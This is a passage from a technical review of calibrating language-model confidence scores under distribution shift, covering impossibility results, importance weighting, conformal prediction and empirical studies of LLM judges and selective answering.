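3. Its calibration errors are |q − 1/4| and |q − 3/4|. These add up to at least 1/2, the distance between 1/4 and 3/4.
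4. At least one of the errors is therefore 1/4 or more.

Collecting more target inputs doesn't help, because step 2 holds for any number of them. By the same argument, the limit is higher if the answers are always wrong in A and always right in B. The errors in A and B then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Reporting 0.5 for every answer ignores the data and never gives an error above 1/2, so no method can have a smaller worst-case error.

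Any useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption that rules out some of the possible targets. Assuming covariate shift leaves only one possible accuracy if the input in the second proof also occurs in the source; otherwise, it rules out neither target.

### Older limits on domain adaptation

Machine-learning theorists found the same obstacle earlier in domain adaptation, which trains a classifier for the target using labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift isn't enough to guarantee success, even when the two sets of inputs look almost identical.

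In their example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are the target. No point belongs to both domains, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. The target labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner would see the same data. Any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The general theorem is that, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labeling consistent with covariate shift gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least 1/2.

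People rarely ask a language model a free-text question twice in exactly the same words, so in practice weighting relies on the stronger assumption that questions with similar representations are equally easy for the model in both domains.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that weighting can increase the target error. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a cutoff, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. Source inputs are spread evenly over the whole range and are labeled 1, except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which are labeled 0. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Without weights, the best cutoff is 0.7, which is wrong only for source inputs above 0.9. Weighting counts only those inputs and moves the cutoff to 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, as in the source, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0, and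 the learner sees the same data in both cases.

Learning succeeds if the inputs are similar in both domains, by a measure suited to the kind of classifier in use, and a single classifier of that kind does well in both. Unlabeled data is enough to test the first condition but not the second. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a related counterexample, which shows that matching features across domains and low source error don't guarantee success on the target, because of conditional shift.

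Unlabeled target inputs provably help in some settings. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, but in those settings most of the examples can be unlabeled target inputs.

Unlabeled inputs are also enough to recover some changes in the probability of a label given the input. Label shift is one such change, because it alters that probability only through the base rates. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also allows the distribution of inputs within each class to change, as long as the same function of the input describes the change in every class. If that function belongs to a suitably restricted family and no class's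 distribution is a combination of the others, unlabeled inputs determine the target distribution. The new textbook doesn't fit this pattern, because the inputs haven't changed.

### How correctness changes for a language model

If the model, prompt, random seed and grading rule are all fixed, the same input always gets the same answer and the same grade. The probability of a correct answer is then 0 or 1, and it can't differ between domains. Conditional shift therefore has to come from a new grading rule, a change in the world, an updated model, or a feature that the representation leaves out.

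The textbook is an example of a **changed rule**, a problem that also affects automatic grading. Afrin and Shihab graded summaries of chat conversations by their overlap with a reference summary, counting an overlap of 0.30 or more as correct. They also checked cutoffs 25% lower and 25% higher. A summary with an overlap of 0.35 passes at 0.30 but fails at 0.375, although neither the summary nor its confidence score has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the grader's version with each graded sample to distinguish a new rule from a new model or a new mix of inputs.

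The price of a stamp is an example of a **changed world**. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,342 facts of this kind, such as who governs a state or coaches a team, and tested six language models on them. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama-2-7B-Chat named Tom Wolf instead of Josh Shapiro. Wolf was governor when the model's training data ended in September 2022.

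They then tested whether existing signals of uncertainty or correctness could pick out the facts that had changed since training. These signals had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57, about as good as guessing. A simple classifier that read the models' internal values did much better, at 0.83 to 0.95. This is consistent with the proofs because the classifier was trained on examples labeled by whether the fact had changed. The result suggests that labels from one set of facts can help find outdated answers about others.

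**Updating the model** can change both its answers and its confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns of this for proprietary models and limits its conclusions to the versions it tested. For example, the old version of the hospital's model might answer a question about a drug interaction correctly with a confidence of 0.95, and the new version might answer it wrongly with the same confidence. If the provider keeps the same model name, the hospital may not know that its calibrator is out of date.

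If the old version is still available, ungraded questions are enough to bound the change in accuracy. When both versions give the same answer, they get the same grade, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of questions on which they disagree. If they disagree on 4% of questions, accuracy has changed by at most 4 points. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a method called DISCERN that approves an update without labels if the disagreement rate is low enough, and otherwise requires labels only where the versions disagree. The paper also notes that a useful update is supposed to change decisions, so the rate often won't be low.

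Capitalization can be an **omitted feature**. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that putting the input text in capitals cut a model's accuracy from 68% to 50%. A domain classifier that ignores case, as word counts often do, could not distinguish the two versions. A calibrator fitted on the ordinary text still reduced the calibration error on the capitalized text from 0.260 to 0.169, but refitting it on graded capitalized text reduced the error to 0.116.

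Omitted features are sometimes easy to add. If the source includes some graded questions in capitals, keeping case in the representation turns the problem back into covariate shift. But adding the date, the grading rule or the model version as a feature only turns conditional shift into a lack of overlap. The source has no graded examples with the new textbook, so there are none to give more weight to.

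### Do some confidence signals transfer better?

A calibrator might survive a change of domain if its confidence score keeps roughly the same relation to correctness. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, compared three such scores on five open models:

- **Linguistic confidence** is how sure an answer sounds, as rated by three of the five models.
- **Token probability** is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
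- **Semantic uncertainty** is based on how many of 20 sampled answers share the most common meaning.

They fitted Platt scaling on one of three data sets (MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test) and applied it to all three. A language model then reworded each answer so that its wording matched the calibrated confidence score, and they measured the calibration error of the new wording. The table gives the average reduction in a version of ECE and how far average confidence exceeded accuracy before calibration.

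| Signal | Fitted on the same data set | Fitted on another data set | Overconfidence, lowest to highest data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic confidence | 40% | 26% | 5 to 36 points |
| Token probability | 47% | 45% | 23 to 28 points |
| Semantic uncertainty | 51% | 44% | 18 to 33 points |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that semantic uncertainty transfers best. It did best when fitted and tested on the same data set, but across data sets it tied with token probability, with each ahead in three of the six transfers. Linguistic confidence was clearly the worst.

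The last column suggests why. Overconfidence in the token probabilities was similar on all three data sets, so a correction learned on one was about right for the others. Linguistic confidence was only slightly too high on average for MMLU but far too high for TruthfulQA. All three signals were too high on every data set, so any correction that lowered confidence was likely to help. The experiment didn't test a target on which the model is underconfident, where lowering confidence would make the error worse.

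Token probability was less reliable in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, which fits its calibrator to whether a model gives the same answer twice. When the calibration and test questions came from the same data set, this method cut the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. When the calibrator moved between two sets of math problems, one in English and one in eight languages, it raised the ECE from 0.101 for the raw probabilities to 0.140. According to the paper, this happened because the relation between token probability and agreement differs between data sets. A score learned from the model's internal values had an ECE of 0.095, slightly better than the raw probabilities.

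This particular failure is fixable without grades. One can sample two answers to each new question, see how often they agree at each score, and refit the calibrator. But agreement is only a substitute for correctness. Write C for the calibrated confidence, R for the probability that a second answer agrees with the first, and Y for the grade. Then

|E[Y | C] − C| ≤ |E[R | C] − C| + |E[Y − R | C]|.

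The left side is the calibration error at a given confidence. The first term on the right is the error in predicting agreement, which we can measure and reduce using ungraded questions. The second term is the gap between agreement and correctness, and measuring it requires graded questions.

That gap also depends on the domain. When the same study used the agreement rate among 100 samples as the confidence, the ECE was 0.037 on math and 0.144 on question answering. A user who had compared the agreement rate with graded answers only on math would have trusted the agreement rate too much on question answering.

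### What shows up without grades

Ungraded target data can show that the questions are new, that the confidence scores have changed, or that two versions of a model disagree. These are good reasons to check a calibrator, but they aren't enough to work out how to correct it. If average confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the questions may have become harder, or a new prompt may have lowered the model's confidence without making its answers less accurate.

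A few graded answers are enough to detect a large change in accuracy. Suppose a teacher grades 25 of the homework helper's history answers against the new textbook and finds 5 correct. If accuracy were still 50%, 5 or fewer would be correct only about 0.2% of the time. The estimate of 20% has a standard error of 8 points. Combining it with the 70% share of history questions, known from the ungraded inputs, gives the correct overall accuracy of 0.41, as long as accuracy on arithmetic is still 90%.

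Stronger guarantees require more labeled examples. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study conformal prediction and require its sets of possible labels to be reliable for every class. Without target labels or an assumption about the shift, a method can meet this requirement only by making its sets larger than necessary on some targets, so they label some target examples from each class. With ten classes, their procedure needs at least 57 labeled examples per class to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a 90% chance of including the right label. If a class has fewer, the procedure has to include it in every set.

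## Tests on language models

Afrin and Shihab ran the most direct test of these methods on language models. They compared weighting, base-rate correction and ordinary calibrators on the same answers, and checked how much a few graded answers from the target domain would help. Weighting made no difference on real tasks.

### The judge study

In the study, LLM judges read a question, a reference answer and an answer written by a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each judge rated how correct the small model's answer was from 0 to 1, and this rating was the confidence score. The questions came from eight domains, with 40 questions each: school math (GSM8K), multiple-choice exams (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), yes-or-no questions that take several steps (StrategyQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), chat summaries (SAMSum) and programming (HumanEval).

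Afrin and Shihab fitted each calibrator on 24 graded answers from one domain and measured its Brier score on 24 answers from another. They used the target domain's other 16 questions without grades as the target inputs for weighting and base-rate correction, and with grades to fit calibrators on the target itself.

Eight domains make 56 ordered pairs, so the eight main judges (1 to 7 billion parameters) gave 448 transfers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. The main judges added another 448 by scoring answers from a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for a total of 1,176.

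### Controls with known shifts

If weighting fails on real tasks, the cause could be bad weights, a lack of overlap or conditional shift. To tell these apart, Afrin and Shihab first built artificial shifts from the judges' real scores, so they knew which assumption held. The table gives the average Brier score of Platt scaling on the target. The correction adjusts the base rate for label shift and uses weighting for the other shifts.

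| Shift | No correction | Estimated correction | True correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, curve that Platt scaling can't fit | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate shift, judge's own curve | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the first control, 75% of answers with below-median scores were right, compared with 25% of those above the median. The source had mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. The study's version of Platt scaling didn't allow a negative slope, so it could do little better than give every answer the same probability. Weighting moved that probability from the source's low accuracy toward the target's higher accuracy.

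This shows the weighting code worked, but the calibrator it produced was useless. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.5 gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, and a calibrator using the true curve would have scored 0.19.

In the second control, Platt scaling could already fit the judge's curve well, so weighting had nothing to correct. To test conditional shift, Afrin and Shihab kept the scores but inverted the accuracy at each one, so that a score that had meant 80% of answers were right now meant 20% were. None of the methods helped, as the impossibility proofs imply.

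In both covariate-shift controls, the target differed from the source only in how common each score was. Neither control covers the homework helper's problem, where easy and hard questions have the same score.

### Moving between real tasks

The judges' raw scores were poor. Over the 448 main transfers, they had an average AUROC of 0.61 and an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. For each calibrator, the table gives the average change in Brier score (negative is better) and the share of transfers in which the calibrator did worse than the raw scores.

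| Calibrator | Grades used | Change in Brier score | Share worse than raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt: source | 24 source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt: weighted | 24 source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt: source, then base-rate correction | 24 source | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature: source | 24 source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature: all domains except the target | 168 from seven domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt: target | 16 target | −0.136 | 12% |
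| Temperature: target | 16 target | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling transferred much better than Platt scaling, probably because it does less damage when the judge is overconfident. Suppose 3 of the 24 source answers are right and the judge's scores hardly separate them from the wrong ones. Platt scaling then gives nearly every answer a probability of about 0.125, which results in a Brier score of 0.62 if 80% of the target answers are right. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so if the judge gave most of the source answers scores above 0.5, the best temperature is high enough to bring every score close to 0.5. The Brier score is then about 0.25 on any target. Platt scaling's slope fell almost to zero, as in this example, in about a fifth of the source fits.

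Even the successful calibrators did little or no better than always reporting 0.5, which would have lowered the average Brier score by 0.164. Temperature scaling on the other seven domains matched that, and temperature scaling on 16 target grades barely beat it. Most of the improvement came from making badly overconfident judges less confident.

The differences between the best methods are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the change in Brier score runs from −0.254 to −0.097 with target grades and from −0.245 to −0.090 with the other seven domains. For the base-rate correction, it runs from −0.050 to +0.088, so the average effect could be zero. Results were similar with the second model's answers. Target temperature scaling again did best, lowering the Brier score by 0.155, and the base-rate correction again made the score worse on average, raising it by 0.043.

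### Equal weights without overlap

The weighted and unweighted versions of Platt scaling gave the same results because the weights were almost equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. The domain classifier told source questions from target questions perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0, so the high effective sample size is not evidence that the two domains overlap well.

The two findings are compatible. With 24 source and 16 target questions, the share of target inputs ρ is 0.4. Suppose the classifier's probability that a question is from the target is spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.34 for the source questions and is above 0.5 for every target question. The separation is perfect, but the source weights range only from 0.64 to 0.77. Divided by their average, they range from 0.91 to 1.09, and the effective sample size is 23.9. The weights are nearly equal because the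 classifier gives all the source questions similar probabilities of being from the target.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that the domains don't overlap when represented by word counts, and make no claim about other representations. The perfect AUROC is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they didn't use cross-fitting and so tested the classifier on the same 40 questions they trained it on. With so many words and word pairs to choose from, a classifier could probably split those questions perfectly into two groups even if they all came from one domain. A lack of overlap is still plausible for tasks as different as programming and summarizing chats.

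The study is also a harsh test of methods that use ungraded inputs, because it gave them only 16. Someone with thousands of target questions could train a better domain classifier on sentence embeddings and estimate the base rate more precisely. More inputs wouldn't create overlap between math problems and chat summaries, but they might help with closer domains, such as general medicine and drug interactions.

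The number of transfers overstates the evidence because the transfers reuse the same eight judges and 320 questions. The grades have problems too. For 65% of the chat summaries, the overlap with the reference was borderline, so a small language model decided whether the summary was correct.

### Better judges and a few target grades

Source calibration did more harm to judges with better raw scores. The table compares Platt scaling on 24 source grades with Platt scaling on 16 target grades.

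| Judges | Raw Brier score | Change with source grades | Change with target grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight main judges | 0.414 | −0.052 | −0.136 |
| Four judges, 7–9 billion parameters | 0.299 | +0.018 | −0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | +0.052 | −0.052 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling on target grades improved the Brier score in every transfer. This result covers only one model, from September 2025, on eight domains, so stronger models may behave differently. The trend still makes sense, because a good judge has less overconfidence to correct, so an intercept carried over from another domain is more likely to add error than remove it.

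Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a change in accuracy could serve as a warning that a calibrator will fail. For any calibrator g, the calibration error on the target satisfies

calibration error ≥ |accuracy − average of g(S)|,

because the average size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the size of their average. If the homework helper's accuracy is 0.62 and its calibrator outputs 0.82, the error is at least 0.20. But the change in accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether Platt scaling would help. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25 for the first model's answers, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 for the second's.

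They then used the bound to try to prove from graded samples that a calibrator had failed. Even with 1,024 grades in each domain, the test detected only 13% of the calibrators whose error exceeded 0.10. Sixteen grades from the target domain were enough to fit a useful temperature, so fitting a temperature is a much better use of a small number of grades.

### Weighted thresholds

Some users need confidence scores mainly to make decisions, such as whether to accept an answer or which answers to shortlist. A calibrator that shifts all the scores can disrupt these decisions. When Afrin and Shihab accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37%.

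Conformal prediction sets the threshold directly from graded examples, and importance weights can adapt it to a new domain. For a multiple-choice question, write aᵢ for 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option on graded question i. A large aᵢ means the model found the correct option unlikely. To keep the right answer on the shortlist with probability 1 − α, the method works as follows:

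1. Give each graded question i a share of the total weight,
 pᵢ = wᵢ / (Σⱼ wⱼ + w(x)),
 where w(x) is the weight of the new question x.
2. Assign the remaining share, w(x) / (Σⱼ wⱼ + w(x)), to a value of infinity. It stands for the new question, whose correct option is unknown.
3. Find the smallest threshold t such that the shares of all the graded questions with aᵢ ≤ t add up to at least 1 − α. If there is none, t is infinite.
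4. Keep every option whose probability is at least 1 − t.

With equal weights, this is ordinary conformal prediction. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under covariate shift and with exact weights, the list includes the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the homework helper answers each multiple-choice question with a list of options, and the list should include the right answer 90% of the time. On all 80 graded arithmetic questions, the correct option has a probability of at least 0.5. On the 20 history questions, it has a probability of 0.5 for 12, 0.2 for 7 and 0.05 for 1. Without weights, the method lists every option with a probability of at least 0.5, and the lists include the right answer for 92 of the 100 questions. On the target, where 70% of questions are about history, the same cutoff gives lists that include the right answer only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6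 = 72% of the time. With weights of 0.375 for arithmetic and 3.5 for history, the cutoff falls to 0.2. The lists get longer, and coverage (the share of lists that include the right answer) rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 96.5%.

### Thresholds from prompt embeddings

Because Lin and colleagues replace w(x) with a fixed value λ (by default the largest graded weight), all new questions share one threshold. They prove that the share of weight at infinity satisfies

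1 / (n_eff + 1) ≤ λ / (Σⱼ wⱼ + λ) ≤ 1 / (√n_eff + 1),

where n_eff is the effective sample size. If n_eff is below 9, the left side is above 0.10. For a coverage target of 90%, the threshold is then infinite and the method keeps every option. This protects users when a few graded questions carry most of the weight.

It doesn't protect them when the domains don't overlap at all. With the default λ, only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If every weight is 0.01, λ is also 0.01 and the threshold is the same as without weights. Low weights on all the graded questions therefore don't make the method more cautious, contrary to what Lin and colleagues suggest. The nearly equal weights in the judge study would have hidden the lack of overlap here too.

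Their guarantee doesn't require covariate shift to hold exactly. Under some independence conditions, they show that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σᵢ E[pᵢ · Dᵢ],

where pᵢ is now computed with λ in place of w(x), and Dᵢ measures how differently a is distributed for questions like graded question i and questions like the new one. The loss of coverage is small if questions with similar embeddings are about equally hard for the model in both domains. Checking that takes target grades, because a change like the new history textbook leaves the embeddings as they were.

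Lin and colleagues tested the method on MMLU questions with six options, sorted into 17 subjects. They set the threshold on one subject and applied it to another, with a coverage target of 90%, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models from families such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. Without weights, median coverage was below 90% for several models, and every model had pairs with coverage well below the target. The new method raised the median for all 16 models and left fewer pairs below the target, but made the answer lists slightly longer. Results were similar with three embedding models and three kinds of domain classifier.

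Coverage improved most for the pairs where it had been lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to the shift instead of just lengthening every list. But lengthening every list would also help those pairs most, because coverage near 100% has little room to improve. A comparison with unweighted lists of the same average length would be a fairer test.

In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) tested a case in which overlap holds by design. Their graded set was half trivia questions from TriviaQA and half math problems from GSM8K, and the target mixed the same two kinds in other proportions. For each new question, they kept only the graded examples with the most similar embeddings and gave the closest ones the most weight. This assumes that questions with similar embeddings come from the same domain.

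They used the resulting threshold to flag wrong answers from Llama-3-8B, aiming to catch a chosen share of them. Over 100 different mixtures, the average share caught was close to the target with or without weights, but the share varied much more from one mixture to another without weights.

### Filtering claims as the questions change

A long answer can contain both true and false claims. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, use a weighted threshold to remove the doubtful ones. In an answer about the code editor Visual Studio Code, for example, their method removed the claim that the program is open source and kept the rest. CoFact works in four steps:

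1. Split each graded answer into separate claims and score how likely each one is to be true.
2. For each graded answer, find the lowest cutoff that removes all its false claims.
3. Compute the weighted 90% quantile of these cutoffs, with the new answer's own weight at infinity as before.
4. Keep the claims in the new answer that score at least as high as that quantile.

If covariate shift holds and the weights are exact, at most 10% of the filtered answers contain a false claim. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also assume that no weight exceeds a fixed limit.

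CoFact's main addition is a way to update the weights as questions arrive one at a time. It runs several density-ratio models side by side and restarts them at different intervals, after 1, 2, 4, 8 or more questions. Models restarted often adapt quickly to a new topic, while those restarted rarely give steadier estimates. CoFact averages their parameters, giving more weight to the models that have recently done well. Hu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average rate of answers with false claims approaches the chosen level as the numbers of graded examples and new questions grow. The proof requires the mix of questions to change slowly enough overall and the density ratio to follow an exponential formula.

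The tests of CoFact used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions (MedLFQA) and its short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages (WikiData), with 2,000 questions and simulated shifts. The table covers a gradual shift toward longer medical answers and less-viewed Wikipedia pages. It gives the share of filtered answers with no false claims, against a target of 90%, and, in brackets, the average share of claims kept. "Fixed weights" come from a single density-ratio model trained on all the target questions in advance.

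| Data set | No weights | Fixed weights | CoFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 81.1% (91.2%) | 84.9% (85.6%) | 89.5% (71.5%) |
| WikiData | 88.4% (78.0%) | 89.5% (76.8%) | 89.6% (74.8%) |

CoFact came within about a point of the target under all four kinds of simulated shift, but these tests favor it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues made each shift by resampling answers from the same pool, so covariate shift holds automatically. They also chose the resampling probabilities with an exponential formula of the kind CoFact assumes.

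When the target mix stayed constant on MedLFQA, the fixed weights gave 85.9% and CoFact gave 90.4%. The fixed weights came from a model trained on all the target questions, so they should have done at least as well as CoFact, which learned from the questions gradually. Part of CoFact's advantage may therefore come from removing more claims rather than from tracking changes in the questions.

A more realistic test used 1,450 questions that people had asked ChatGPT, in chronological order. The first half set the threshold and the second half was the target. CoFact fell short of 90% for roughly the first 50 questions and was close to it after about 150, while results with the unweighted threshold stayed below 90%.

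### Answering or abstaining

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) study a model that answers only when it is confident enough. They aim for an error rate of at most 10% among the questions it answers. They try many confidence thresholds on graded examples and compute an upper limit on the error rate at each, with 95% confidence. They then choose the threshold with the highest participation (the share of questions answered) among those where this limit is at most 10%.

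The threshold was moved from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each, to the easier science questions of ARC Challenge. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's participation on ARC by number of ARC grades available.

| Threshold set on | 0 grades | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 28.8% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, weighted | 37.8% | 37.8% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
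| ARC | 0% | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 70.4% |
| Both, pooled | 28.8% | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 41.7% |

Weighting raised participation by nine points and used no ARC grades. This is an improvement only if the error rate on the answered questions stayed within 10%, which participation rates don't measure. A threshold set from 100 ARC grades alone allowed far more answers than the weighted one. Adding the MMLU-Pro examples to those grades made the threshold too strict again. For the other two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the unweighted MMLU-Pro threshold allowed no answers on ARC.

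The zeros at 25 grades follow from the formula for the upper limit. If the model makes no errors on n answered examples, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 11.3% for 25 examples and first drops below 10% at 29, so no threshold can pass with fewer than 29 answered examples.

Salem and colleagues also moved thresholds from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, two datasets of factual questions with free-text answers. Participation was zero for every method. They attribute this to differences between the datasets, but a threshold chosen using 500 graded TriviaQA answers also allowed no answers, so the source data can't be the only problem. Most likely, no large enough group of answers selected by confidence score had an error rate below 10%.

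A smaller shift within ARC shows the opposite danger. The researchers set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the target questions hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, up from 11% of trials before the shift. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced this to zero. The researchers defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which exaggerates the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the figures were 31% with a single threshold and 2% with separate ones.

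Much of that advantage came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared a more elaborate version of the separate thresholds with a single threshold strict enough that the model answered the same share of questions. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were equally good at keeping the error rate within 10% at each level of difficulty.

Weighting the questions could not correct for a change in the prompt. Qwen3-4B's error rate on ARC was 7.3% with the original prompt and 20.3% at the same threshold with a new prompt that asked it to reason step by step. The questions were the same, so their importance weights would all have been 1. Resetting the threshold using graded answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but participation fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.
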